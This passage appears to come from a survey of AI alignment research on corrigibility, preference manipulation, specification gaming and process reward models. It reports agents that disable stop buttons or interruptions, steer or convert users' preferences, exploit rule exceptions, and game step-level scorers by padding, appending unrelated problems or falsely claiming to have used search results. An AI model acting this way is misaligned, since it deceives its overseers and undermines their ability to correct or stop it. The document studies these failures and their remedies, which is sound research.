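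An agent that uses direct learning does have an incentive to get more information, which could be harmless or could mean interrogating the user by force. Direct learning also requires the designer to assume how feedback relates to preferences. The agent cannot check that assumption from experience, because it never observes the true reward. If the assumption is wrong, the agent may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative.

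A counterfactual agent avoids this difficulty by predicting how the user would have set the numbers if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as walking to the user and staying there. It predicts that the user would have chosen diamonds, so it gathers diamonds. This requires learning enough about how the user makes corrections to predict them in a situation that never happened. The agent may also ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy.

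An agent can combine the two approaches by learning an uninfluenceable goal while ignoring possible changes to the learning process. If the learning process causes problems, the user can replace it, and the agent has no reason to stop them.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues for a related distinction on theoretical grounds. An agent with a settled goal gains if people become less likely to override it, while an agent that is uncertain of its goal can gain by deferring to them. Here, "settled" means that the agent is certain of its goal and doesn't expect people to catch its errors, since an agent that does expect this also benefits from their overrides. By this reasoning, a direct learner's incentive to consult the user may fade as it becomes more certain, unless it still expects to make mistakes.

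### When the reward depends on past corrections

These guarantees depend on several assumptions. For agents that use their present reward function, Everitt and colleagues assume that the reward for a step depends on the state, but not the reward parameters, at that step. For direct learning, they assume that the reward does not depend on the user's feedback. They also assume that the parameters and the feedback do not directly affect the state, so the state cannot include a log of corrections.

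A reward can depend on past events and still satisfy these assumptions. For example, the agent might earn reward for a diamond only if it first opened a gate, which is allowed because opening a gate is not a correction. But a reward that depends on the record of corrections breaks the assumptions, and the agent again has an incentive to steer the user.

Take an agent that ignores its later changes of goal and currently earns 1 per rock. If it passes the user, it expects to deliver five rocks. Going round the user, or turning back for a second correction, takes enough time to cost it one rock. Its planned returns depend on how corrections enter the reward:

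| Effect of each correction | Pass the user once | Avoid the user | Turn back for a second correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| −3 | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| +3 | 8 | 4 | 10 |

A designer might set the reward for being corrected to −3 to save the user's time, but the agent would then avoid the user. Setting it to +3 to encourage the agent to accept correction makes it collect corrections it doesn't need. The agent still ignores its later change of goal, as designed, but that no longer helps because its present reward function itself rewards or penalizes correction.

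Direct learning has the same weakness. Suppose the user dislikes correcting the agent. An agent that learns this perfectly can please the user by making fewer mistakes or by hiding them. Even the robot from the opening section that earned reward for coffee only if somebody had asked for it could gain by getting people to ask.

Everitt and colleagues note that each of their designs can use a history-based reward. To keep the guarantees, though, the designer has to leave corrections out of the part of the history that determines the reward, including indirect traces such as a camera image of the user shaking their head. If the reward has to reflect corrections, a counterfactual agent could use the corrections the user would have made under the safe policy, which the agent cannot change.

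### When the person changes too

So far the user has had one true preference, which the agent could learn or evade, but preferences can also change. Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it for fast food. If the assistant is trained to maximize her future satisfaction, it may earn more reward by easing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to keep to her diet. Alice would then be truly satisfied, even though her earlier self might be horrified.

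*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) uses this example to introduce dynamic-reward Markov decision processes. These add a "cognitive state" $\theta$ to the usual state, covering whatever affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and moods. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, and the AI's actions can change $\theta$. The same person can therefore score the same event differently as $\theta$ changes.

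In one of their examples, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, and he becomes a conspiracy theorist for as long as it keeps showing them. The original Bob values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. The converted Bob values being left alone at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at 100. If each step is scored by Bob's values at the time, three steps of conspiracy theories score $-100 + 100 + 100 = 100$, while leaving him alone scores 30, so the optimal policy is to convert him.

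*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) observes that these models resemble reward machines, though a person's cognitive state, unlike a reward machine's state, can affect how the world responds.

The designer could add $\theta$ to the state, like the coffee bit, and use a single reward function. The most natural way to do this scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, which is the rule that favours converting Bob. Putting the full history in the state would accommodate any other scoring rule too, but the designer would still have to choose one.

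### Eight ways to decide whose preferences count

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what an optimal AI does to three people: Bob, who starts out with no interest in conspiracy theories; Derek, who longs to be a poet but would be miserable as one; and a news reader who enjoys clickbait at first but later becomes disillusioned with all the recommendations.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Bob | Derek | News reader, over a short run |
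|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, then clickbait on the last step |
| Final | The person at the end | Converts him | Encourages poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial | The person at the start | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
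| Constrained real-time | The person at each step, but the AI may not alter how their preferences develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
| Myopic | The person now, for one step only | Leaves him alone | Encourages poetry | Clickbait |
| Privileged | One version of the person, chosen in advance | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

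The final objective gives the AI the most freedom to influence people, because it ignores what the person wanted earlier. It favours converting Bob even in a one-step run, by 100 to 10. In Derek's case, the AI keeps him writing until the last step and then stops, so that the Derek who judges his unhappy years as a poet still longs to be one.

Using the initial preferences seems safer, since changing Bob's mind cannot change the scoring. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI starts, the AI keeps him one. Derek's initial preferences call for actions that also change him, so the AI changes him anyway. Carroll and colleagues count this as an incentive for influence, because every optimal policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would if the AI did nothing. Their definition is broader than that of a control incentive, since it includes side effects.

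The two objectives that avoid bad influence in all three of these examples do so by making the AI very cautious. ParetoUD accepts a policy only if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as having no AI. Among those policies, it picks one that can't be improved for one version without making it worse for another. For Bob and Derek, that means doing nothing. In many settings, doing nothing may be the only option that every version accepts.

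Doing nothing isn't always right, though. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Carroll and colleagues give this example the same numbers and transitions as Bob's. Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula based only on those numbers and transitions can do both. Somebody has to decide which changes are good for a person, or describe the situation in enough detail to tell the two cases apart.

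Real systems already reflect this choice, usually implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that training recommender systems on clicks resembles the real-time objective, and that training a language model on human judgements of finished answers resembles the final or the myopic one. Learning a reward model once and then optimising it over long conversations resembles the initial objective. These comparisons depend on simplifying assumptions. The paper's examples are tiny, and the researchers assume that the AI knows each version's reward function and how it changes. They argue that this last assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the problem remains even with perfect knowledge of what people would say.

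### Replies since 2024

The same problem can arise with groups. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* suggests that an AI serving many people may have an incentive to make their preferences less diverse, since similar preferences may be easier to satisfy. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar incentive involving one person, in a cooking game where players enjoy a task more the more often they do it. Each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who likes delivering onions can get more enjoyment than one who likes delivering plates. An AI partner could gain by blocking the plates until the player switches to onions and learns to enjoy delivering them.

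One possible answer is to serve the preferences people would have if they were better informed. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers this a partial solution. The approach works if Alice has only been misled about nutrition, but not if she is fully informed and has come to value different things through drift, choice or an experience that changed her.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose regulating how preferences change instead of choosing which version of a person to satisfy. Under their proposal, an AI's influence should leave people's values coherent, well informed and free from manipulation, and people should endorse the changes on reflection. This would allow an AI to encourage Diana, which ParetoUD does not. But the proposal needs a way to tell reflective endorsement from successful manipulation, because a converted Bob would also endorse his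 conversion.

It also needs data about how people change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) notes that applied alignment methods often rely on a single snapshot of people's preferences, which cannot show whether someone who answers differently next month has changed their mind or is just inconsistent. Following the same people over time can help separate the two.

Kanwal and Tran also review evidence that asking people what they want partly creates the answer. People favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate, and their preferences can depend on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. This is a problem for uninfluenceable learning, which needs a fact about the person that is settled before the agent asks. A counterfactual agent could still use the answer to a question that its designers worded in advance.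 The agent could not change that answer, but a different wording might have given it a different goal.

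## Can an agent satisfy a rule by preventing the situation the rule covers?

A designer who does not want to depend on what people say they want can give the agent a fixed rule. But many such rules apply only in certain situations, such as when a person asks the agent to stop, and the agent may be able to prevent those situations.

### A rule that is true because nobody asked

The rule "whenever a person requests a stop, the agent eventually stops" becomes

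$$\mathbf{G}(\text{request} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{stop}).$$

In temporal logic, "if A then B" is shorthand for "not A, or B" (*Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees*, 2023). At any step without a request, "not request" is true, so the part in brackets is true whatever the agent does. If nobody ever makes a request, the part in brackets is true at every step, so the history satisfies the whole formula. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction.

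Most methods that train agents on such formulas aim for the policy with the highest probability of satisfying them, as Shao notes. Suppose that an agent that tries to obey a request succeeds with probability 0.95, because its brakes sometimes fail, and that it can also prevent requests at no cost, for example by unplugging the stop button. The probabilities of satisfying the rule are then:

| Requests, if the agent allows them | Allow and try to obey | Prevent |
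|---|---|---|
| One in every fifth run | 0.99 | 1 |
| One in every run | 0.95 | 1 |
| Ten in every run, with independent failures | 0.60 | 1 |

Preventing requests is always better if doing so does not endanger anything else in the formula. Even an attempt at prevention that works only one time in ten helps. If the agent tries to obey whenever prevention fails, the probability of satisfying the rule for a single request rises from 0.95 to 0.955. If unplugging the button ruined the rest of the task 3% of the time, the agent would still do it, but at 6% it would not.

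With perfect brakes, both policies would score 1, so the agent would have no reason to prefer either. But stopping usually interrupts the agent's work, so a small additional reward for the work would make unplugging the button score higher.

Prevention isn't always bad. A robot that works so carefully that nobody wants to stop it also satisfies the rule vacuously, just as a building that never catches fire satisfies a rule that its alarm must sound during a fire. The formula is true in both the good and bad cases. Adding "and somebody eventually requests a stop" doesn't help, because the agent could then provoke one request, obey it and prevent the rest.

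### How often trained agents leave a rule untested

*Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) tests whether part of a formula made any difference to a successful run. In one example, an agent crosses a frozen lake to a goal without falling into a hole. If it steps on a square labelled *act*, it must later visit one labelled *reset*. Two eight-move routes reach the goal, one that visits both squares and one that avoids *act*.

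Bacchiani checks a run by replacing *reset* with something impossible, which turns the last condition into "never step on *act*". If the run still satisfies the formula, its success did not depend on the duty to reset. The vacuity of a policy is the share of its successful runs that still satisfy the formula after this replacement.

Bacchiani trained 50 agents with each of three rewards. Agents rewarded only for satisfying the formula had a vacuity 0.24 higher, on average, than other agents that performed equally well. Agents whose reward also included shaping for progress through the formula had a vacuity 0.17 lower than comparable agents. In a taxi task, every trained agent, whichever reward it had, avoided the maintenance warning that would have required it to return to a depot.

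These results show that we can learn little from a satisfaction rate of 100% about what an agent would do if the situation arose. The agents in both tasks could have carried out the duty without fail, so the results aren't evidence that agents avoid a rule because they might break it.

Bacchiani also trained agents in a version of the Safe Interruptibility world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the agent can press a button that disables interruptions. When trained with only the task reward, 47 of 50 agents pressed it. When the formula was "reach the goal and never press the button", none did. Forbidding a way of preventing interruptions can work, but only if the designer anticipates it.

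### Controllers that break their own assumptions

The same problem occurs in reactive synthesis, where software builds a controller from a logical specification. The specification usually has the form "if the environment meets these assumptions, the system gives these guarantees". *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) compares this to a football coach who promises to win a match if none of the team's players gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by winning, or by injuring one of them in the last few minutes.

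In one example, the designer assumes that a client will keep sending requests forever but will never repeat a request before the system has granted it. If the client behaves this way, the system should grant every request at the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after the first request the client can only stop asking or ask again before the request is granted, and both break the assumption.

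A stricter reading of the specification blocks this trick. It requires the system to meet its step-by-step requirements for as long as the environment meets its own, and the missing grant violates one of them before the client has done anything wrong. But if the system only has to grant each request *eventually*, it can again refuse forever, because it doesn't violate that requirement at any particular step. The same applies to the stop rule, which also contains the word "eventually".

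Another option is to allow only assumptions that the system cannot break. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) requires that the system cannot trivially falsify an assumption, and *Low-Effort Specification Debugging and Analysis* (2014) describes checks for positions from which a system could falsify one. This is safe but can exclude useful assumptions. For example, robots that share a building with people can nearly always get in their way, so a designer could assume almost nothing about where the people will go.

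### Leaving the other side a way to succeed

*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) keeps such assumptions and restricts the controller instead. Its example is a maze with three columns and two rows, in which only the middle column connects the rows. A robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. A moving obstacle, itself a second robot, must keep visiting the other two corners. Neither can enter an occupied cell. The designer assumes that the obstacle will keep visiting its corners, because otherwise it could block the middle column forever.

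Given this problem, a standard synthesis tool produced a strategy in which the robot waits until the obstacle has moved to the upper row, then goes to the obstacle's lower left corner and stays there. The obstacle can no longer complete its rounds, so the assumption is false and the robot has formally succeeded, though it never visits the upper left corner.

Majumdar and colleagues add a requirement called non-conflictingness. After every finite history that the robot's strategy allows, the environment must have some way to continue that meets its assumption. Parking in the obstacle's corner violates this immediately. Under the new strategy, the robot lets the obstacle pass, follows it through the middle, and waits for the obstacle to reach its corner before going to its own.

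Like the modal tasks discussed earlier, this requirement is about what could still happen, so no additional LTL condition can replace it. The algorithm has to examine every continuation a strategy leaves open, which it does with four nested loops instead of the usual three.

The table compares the strategies from the two algorithms for mazes of different sizes. A strategy's number of states measures its complexity.

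| Maze (columns × rows) | Standard algorithm | Non-conflicting algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 2 | 10 states, under 1 s | 46 states, under 1 s |
| 3 × 10 | 34 states, under 1 s | 1,401 states, 8 s |
| 3 × 20 | 64 states, 21 s | 5,799 states, 201 s |
| 63 × 2 | 397 states, under 1 s | 14,259 states, 32 s |

Every strategy in the middle column works by blocking the obstacle. Much of the difference in size is because parking in a corner is simpler than sharing a maze. When the obstacle could jump over the robot, and so couldn't be blocked, the standard strategy for the 3 × 20 maze grew to 3,926 states, compared with 6,000 for the non-conflicting one. The new algorithm was still slower, taking 163 seconds compared with 37 for the standard algorithm, but the worst-case running times of both grow at the same rate with the size of the problem.

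The requirement only keeps it possible for the environment to succeed, and the researchers point out that the environment may not be flexible enough to do so. If the obstacle had to recharge in the lower left before going to the upper right, the robot's polite strategy could still block it. The algorithm also needs a complete model of the environment, which a reinforcement learning agent usually lacks.

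An analogous requirement for the stop rule would be that somebody can always make a request. An agent could move the only stop button to the basement and still meet this requirement. If the move reduced the chance of a request to 1%, the agent would satisfy the stop rule with probability 0.9995.

### Creating an exception

Some rules have exceptions, and an agent can gain by making an exception apply. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) calls this norm avoidance. One example, from work by Emery Neufeld and colleagues, is a "vegan" Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts, except that it may eat an orange ghost in self-defence when one is next to it. Since eating ghosts earns points, the agent does best by seeking out orange ghosts.

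In another example, a tram is allowed to exceed the speed limit only when it is late. It waits at a stop to pick up extra passengers, which makes it late, and then speeds. Alcaraz doesn't want to forbid every delay, since the tram might have a good reason to wait, such as an unusually crowded stop. In that case, the tram should make up the time by waiting less at the next stop.

Alcaraz's remedy records whether the agent is responsible for an exception, meaning it could have chosen an action that made the exception less likely. The agent's first priority is to avoid outright violations, its second is to avoid exploiting exceptions it is responsible for, and its last is reward. The second priority makes some allowance for exceptions that arose while the agent was pursuing another legitimate goal. In six small test cases, a policy that only maximised reward behaved as intended in one, while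 the best version of the remedy did so in all six.

The test cases were tiny and had no random events. The method needs labels for goals, violations and exceptions, and it covers only exceptions that the agent creates for itself. Alcaraz warns that two agents could create exceptions for each other.

### Rules about what to do after a violation

A robot that must not break vases should clean up if it breaks one anyway. Philosophers call this second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation. The obvious formula for both duties is

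$$\mathbf{G}\neg\text{vase} \;\wedge\; \mathbf{G}(\text{vase} \to \mathbf{F}\,\text{clean}).$$

The second half of the formula adds nothing to the first. If the robot never breaks a vase, the second half is vacuously true. If it breaks one, the first half is permanently false, so the whole formula is false whether or not the robot cleans up. A robot that maximises the probability of satisfying the formula therefore has no reason, after breaking a vase, to clean up or to spare the remaining vases.

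One way to avoid this is to reward each duty separately. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that could do so, named after a *Star Wars* device that limits what a droid can do. The bolt has its own sensors and a set of temporal logic formulas, each with a reward. It rewards the agent for satisfying the formulas and reports the progress made on each, so the agent can learn to comply without access to the bolt's sensor data. For example, a robot serving drinks at a party could learn not to give alcohol to minors even though only the bolt has information about the guests' ages.

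In their experiments, De Giacomo and colleagues restarted a training run whenever the agent could no longer satisfy any of the formulas. With the combined vase formula, the run would end as soon as a vase broke, so the robot would never practise cleaning up. Using two formulas instead would allow the run to continue.

Suppose the bolt gives a reward of 10 at the end of a run for satisfying the first formula and 3 for satisfying the second. A robot that breaks nothing gets 13, one that breaks a vase and cleans up gets 3, and one that leaves the mess gets 0. These rewards rank the robots correctly, but the robot that breaks nothing gets 3 points for a duty it never had to carry out. A designer could avoid this by giving 3 points for each actual clean-up instead, but then a robot that breaks four vases and cleans up after each one gets 12, more than the 10 for breaking none.

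*Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) penalises violations instead of rewarding compliance. If the penalty is 10 points for breaking a vase and 3 for leaving a mess, the robot can't gain points by creating a duty and then fulfilling it. The paper's case studies cover exceptions, duties with a time limit and duties that follow violations.

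The designer still has to set the penalties high enough that the agent doesn't benefit from violations. In a follow-up paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025) acknowledge that they set these penalties by trial and error in their first version and had to retrain the agent whenever the rules changed. The new version treats each rule as a separate objective with its own priority and calculates the weights, with formal guarantees about minimising violations.

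Penalizing an agent for ignoring stop requests doesn't remove its incentive to prevent them. If the penalty is 10 and the agent fails to obey 5% of the time, each request reduces its reward by 0.5 on average, and the agent can avoid that loss by preventing the request.

### Penalising changes to the world

All these methods require a list of what the agent must not do. An alternative is to penalise the agent for disturbing its surroundings in general, which might cover a disabled stop button without anyone having to mention it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the reward at each step:

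$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the actual state is from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The baseline comes from a remembered or imagined past, and the researchers compare three choices:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning.
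- **Stepwise inaction:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing on its last step only.

Two small gridworlds show why the choice matters. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, while the agent has to reach a goal elsewhere. Eating the sushi is irreversible and counts as damage when measured against the starting state, so the agent takes the sushi off the belt before the person can eat it.

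In the second gridworld, the belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent gets 50 points for taking it off. Under the inaction baseline, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a difference, and the agent keeps losing points for it. Suppose the penalty is 1 point per step. If the agent leaves the vase safe for the remaining 15 steps, it loses 15 points, but if it soon puts the vase back on the belt, it loses only a few and keeps the 50.

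The stepwise baseline avoids both problems. The sushi would have moved along the belt even without the agent's last action, so the agent gets no penalty for the meal. The agent gets only one penalty for rescuing the vase, because from then on the baseline also contains a rescued vase. To catch delayed damage from an action such as putting a vase on the belt, the method also compares what would happen later with and without that action if the agent did nothing more.

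With the researchers' preferred measure of distance, in its discounted form, trained agents behaved as follows:

| Baseline | Sushi | Vase |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Takes the person's food away | Rescues it |
| Inaction | Leaves the food alone | Rescues it, then puts it back |
| Stepwise inaction | Leaves the food alone | Rescues it |

That measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to possible states:

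$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{s} \max\big(R(s'_t; s) - R(s_t; s),\; 0\big),$$

where $S$ is the set of all states and $R(x; s)$ runs from 0, if the agent cannot get from $x$ to $s$, to 1, if it is already there. A simpler measure, which asks only how easily the agent could return to the baseline, failed in a third gridworld. The agent had to push a box out of its way, and since it could not fully undo any push, it paid the maximum penalty even for a harmless one. It therefore took the shortest route and pushed the box into a corner for good. Relative reachability penalises this more, because a box in a corner rules out many more states.

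Alex Turner and colleagues later generalised the measure. Their version, attainable utility, measures how well the agent could still do on a range of other reward functions. Krakovna and colleagues found, in a revised version of their own paper, that attainable utility also avoided all three failures when combined with the stepwise baseline.

A further test concerned an off switch that would end the run before the agent reached its goal, unless the agent disabled it. None of the penalties based on the starting state led the agent to do so. With the inaction baseline, the agent disabled the switch if the relative reachability or attainable utility penalty counted only losses, but not if it counted gains as well. A likely reason is that in the imagined past the agent has been switched off, so staying on loses no options by comparison. Counting every difference has its own cost, since it also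 discourages the agent from improving things. The researchers did not run the stepwise baseline in this test. (A later section discusses training agents not to care when they are shut down.)

These are proofs of concept from 2018 and 2019. The researchers chose $\beta$ by checking which value gave the best behaviour on a hidden score, which a designer wouldn't have for a new task. The agents also had a perfect model of what would happen if they did nothing, and calculating reachability between all pairs of states is impractical in anything much larger than a gridworld. Doing nothing can also be a poor standard for comparison. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing means a crash, which would spill any coffee in the car anyway, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling it.

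A penalty of this kind might deter an agent from destroying a stop button, if $\beta$ is large enough for the penalty to outweigh the gain. It would probably do less to deter the agent from distracting people so that they don't think of pressing the button, because nearly every state would remain as easy to reach as before.

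## Does judging every step make a reward harder to game?

Another way to discourage an agent from cheating is to check its work as it goes along. When a language model solves a maths problem, outcome-based supervision rewards only the final answer, while process-based supervision rewards each step of the working, as judged by a person or a program. If bad steps earn nothing, the model should have fewer ways to cheat.

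Early results on judging each step were encouraging. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato et al., 2022) found that feedback on steps and feedback on final answers led to similar numbers of right answers on school word problems. Getting the steps right too required feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated it. On harder problems, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found that a scorer trained on step labels picked out correct solutions better than one trained on final answers.

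### How a process reward model works

People cannot mark every step a model writes during training, so developers train a process reward model to do it. This is a model that scores each step of a solution, given the steps before it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, write the score of step $i$ as

$$r_i = R_\theta(p, \tau_{1:i-1}, \tau_i),$$

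where $p$ is the problem, $\tau_{1:i-1}$ are the earlier steps and $\tau_i$ is the current one. The reward is therefore history-dependent by construction. Whether "so $x = 6$" is a correct step depends on the equation two lines above it.

The coffee robot's memory bit recorded something that happened in the world. Here the agent writes the history itself and usually decides where each step ends, so it can change both without getting better at maths.

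The scorer needs labelled steps to learn from. Lightman and colleagues' dataset has 800,000 human labels but covers only 12,000 problems, so researchers have looked for cheaper sources of labels. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a language model check each solution 16 times and took a majority vote on every step. Scorers trained on these votes found errors slightly better than scorers whose labels came from a checker that could see the correct answer (67.5 against 66.4 on a 100-point scale). Rahman and colleagues suggest that seeing the answer misled the checker into passing flawed steps when the solution ended correctly and failing sound ones when it didn't.

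Developers use the finished scorer either to pick the best of several solutions or to supply the reward in training. Liu and colleagues conclude that step scores often beat outcome scores for picking solutions, but that their advantage in training is less clear. One likely reason is that picking from, say, 16 solutions is affected only by the scorer's mistakes on those 16, while training changes what the model writes and pushes it towards whatever the scorer overrates.

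### Turning step scores into one reward

When each step of a solution gets its own score, the rule for combining the scores also creates incentives. Suppose a scorer gives simple, sound steps 0.9 and wrong steps 0.2. It gives the five steps of a correct solution to a hard problem 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, because the difficult part is harder to judge.

| Rule | Correct solution | Wrong step, then a sound one | The same, plus eight trivial steps | One harmless remark, no solution |
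|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 1.1 | 8.3 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Product | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| Last step | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Summing or averaging step scores rewards padding an answer with trivial steps. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a proposal to replace the sum with the minimum, so that trivial steps cannot make up for a wrong one. But every extra step is then another chance to lose reward, so the safest answer attempts nothing.

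The last-step rule ignores earlier mistakes if the scorer judges each step separately. Some scorers instead estimate the chance that the whole solution will succeed, so their last score should be lower after an early error. The reward then depends only on that last score, and the model gains from anything that raises it.

Rahman and colleagues tested a mixture in which 40% of the reward was the share of correct steps and 60% was the scorer's verdict on the whole solution:

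$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y,$$

where the scorer accepts $k$ of the $n$ steps, and $y$ is 1 if it accepts the solution and 0 if not. A solution with one wrong step in two earns 0.20 for its steps. Adding eight trivial steps makes that one wrong step in ten, which earns 0.36.

Padding cannot lift a rejected solution above an accepted one, because the steps are worth at most 0.4 and the verdict is worth 0.6. But the training method compares each solution with 15 others for the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all 16 get the same verdict, only the share of correct steps distinguishes them. The method also divides each solution's distance from the average by the spread of rewards in the group, so even a small advantage from padding can have a large effect.

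### Padding, merging and changing the subject

The model did learn to pad its solutions. After 80 training updates, it solved one problem about number bases in 19 steps. After 270 updates, it took 39 steps to reach the same answer, with separate steps for remarks such as one about needing to understand the notation. This reward rule led to the lowest accuracy of the four that Rahman and colleagues compared.

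A different rule had the opposite effect, leading the model to put its whole solution into a single step when no penalty prevented this. The rule gave each correct step a reward of 1 divided by the number of steps, so ten correct steps earned 0.1 each, while one long correct step earned 1. The training method then subtracted the average step reward from every step, so a ten-step solution lost that average ten times and a one-step solution lost it once.

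The most damaging exploit arose when the reward was the scorer's final verdict rather than a count of steps. At first, nothing restricted the format of the answer, and the model learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it answered 2.5 to a question about a walk, where the correct answer was 204, and then correctly multiplied two numbers by −½. The scorer gave it full marks. Two scorers that checked steps failed this way within 50 to 100 updates, and one that judged only the answer failed at about update 400. Accuracy on the test problems fell to nearly zero.

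Rahman and colleagues stopped this by giving no reward to a response with more than one final answer or with any text after it. With that restriction, a model trained on the verdict of a scorer that explained its judgement of each step averaged 47.4% on six sets of maths problems, compared with 43.9% for a model rewarded for matching the known answers. Training with a scorer that marked the steps without explaining its marks gave 44.1%, about the same as using the known answers, so the written explanations seem to have mattered more than the marks.

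### Fluent steps and empty ones

A scorer can also be wrong about the steps themselves. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, edited thousands of solutions and measured how the scores of two widely used process reward models changed. The scores run from 0 to 1.

| Edit | Average change, Qwen scorer | Average change, Skywork scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
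| Make it wordier | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Change the numbers in the question only | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Remove the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Both scorers rightly ignored changes of style. Skywork's scores barely fell when the reasoning contained an unfounded assumption. Qwen's usually fell a lot, but many of the corrupted solutions kept nearly their full score. Removing the question hardly changed the scores, even though neither scorer could then determine whether a solution answered it. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that such models detect fluency rather than verify reasoning. That fits Skywork better than Qwen, whose scores changed sharply when the numbers no longer matched.

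They then trained a small language model on competition problems, using only step scores as the reward. With a smaller Skywork scorer and the last-step rule, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen scorer and the minimum rule, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero. The model had stopped doing any maths and answered every problem with the harmless remark from the table above, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

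Tiwari and colleagues tested what the Skywork scorer had been rewarding by rewording the trained model's solutions to a fresh set of problems without changing their mathematical content. The average score dropped from 0.641 to 0.472, compared with 0.246 before training, so about 43% of the gain came from style. The rest survived the rewording, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning, because the model still got almost nothing right in training. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model, so its only practical way to increase its reward was to exploit the scorer. Reward and accuracy might diverge less on easier problems.

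### When a right answer hides bad work

Checking only the outcome also has a weakness, which matters most when people need more than the answer. A research assistant that searches the web should base its answer on what it finds. If its reward depends only on well-formed searches and a correct answer, it can run searches, ignore the results and answer from memory. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*.

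Ma and colleagues replaced a search result with the single word "content" and looked at what the agent wrote next. An agent trained on format and answers wrote that it had found the information, then moved on. They report that this was typical but don't give a rate. They also found that when such an agent had more tools to choose from, 94.6% of its calls went to web search and only 3.2% to the browser that opens the pages. This shows that the agent relied mostly on one tool, but it could still have been using what the searches returned.

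Their remedy rewards the steps. After each search, the agent has to declare whether the results helped and cite the ones it used. A simple check gives +1 if the declaration is consistent and the cited results exist, and −1 otherwise. An agent could pass this check by citing results at random, so a further reward tests whether the declaration depends on the evidence:

- If the agent said the results helped, the trainer swaps the cited passages for irrelevant ones. The agent earns more the further its probability of saying "helpful" falls.
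- If the agent said they didn't help, the trainer inserts a passage that looks relevant. The agent earns more the further that probability rises.

Bacchiani's test for vacuous rules also changed one thing to see whether it had made any difference. This kind of reward is harder to earn with fluent writing, because it depends on how the agent's judgement responds to the swap. But the agent still earns reward for finding the inserted passage helpful even if the passage is false.

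Another language model also judges whether the final answer follows from the cited evidence. This judgment counts most early in training, and the correctness of the answer counts more later.

On one set of questions that require combining several facts, the resulting agent got 78.0% right, compared with 67.4% for an agent with the same tools but only the format and answer rewards. When the researchers added a useless tool, the new agent's score on biomedical questions fell from 45.6 to 43.9, while a comparable agent's fell from 38.9 to 31.8. The step rewards may not be the only cause of these gains, because the new agent had first learned from examples written by a stronger model. But an agent trained only on those examples got 41.9% on the first set, so the examples alone were not enough.

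### Letting the outcome decide first

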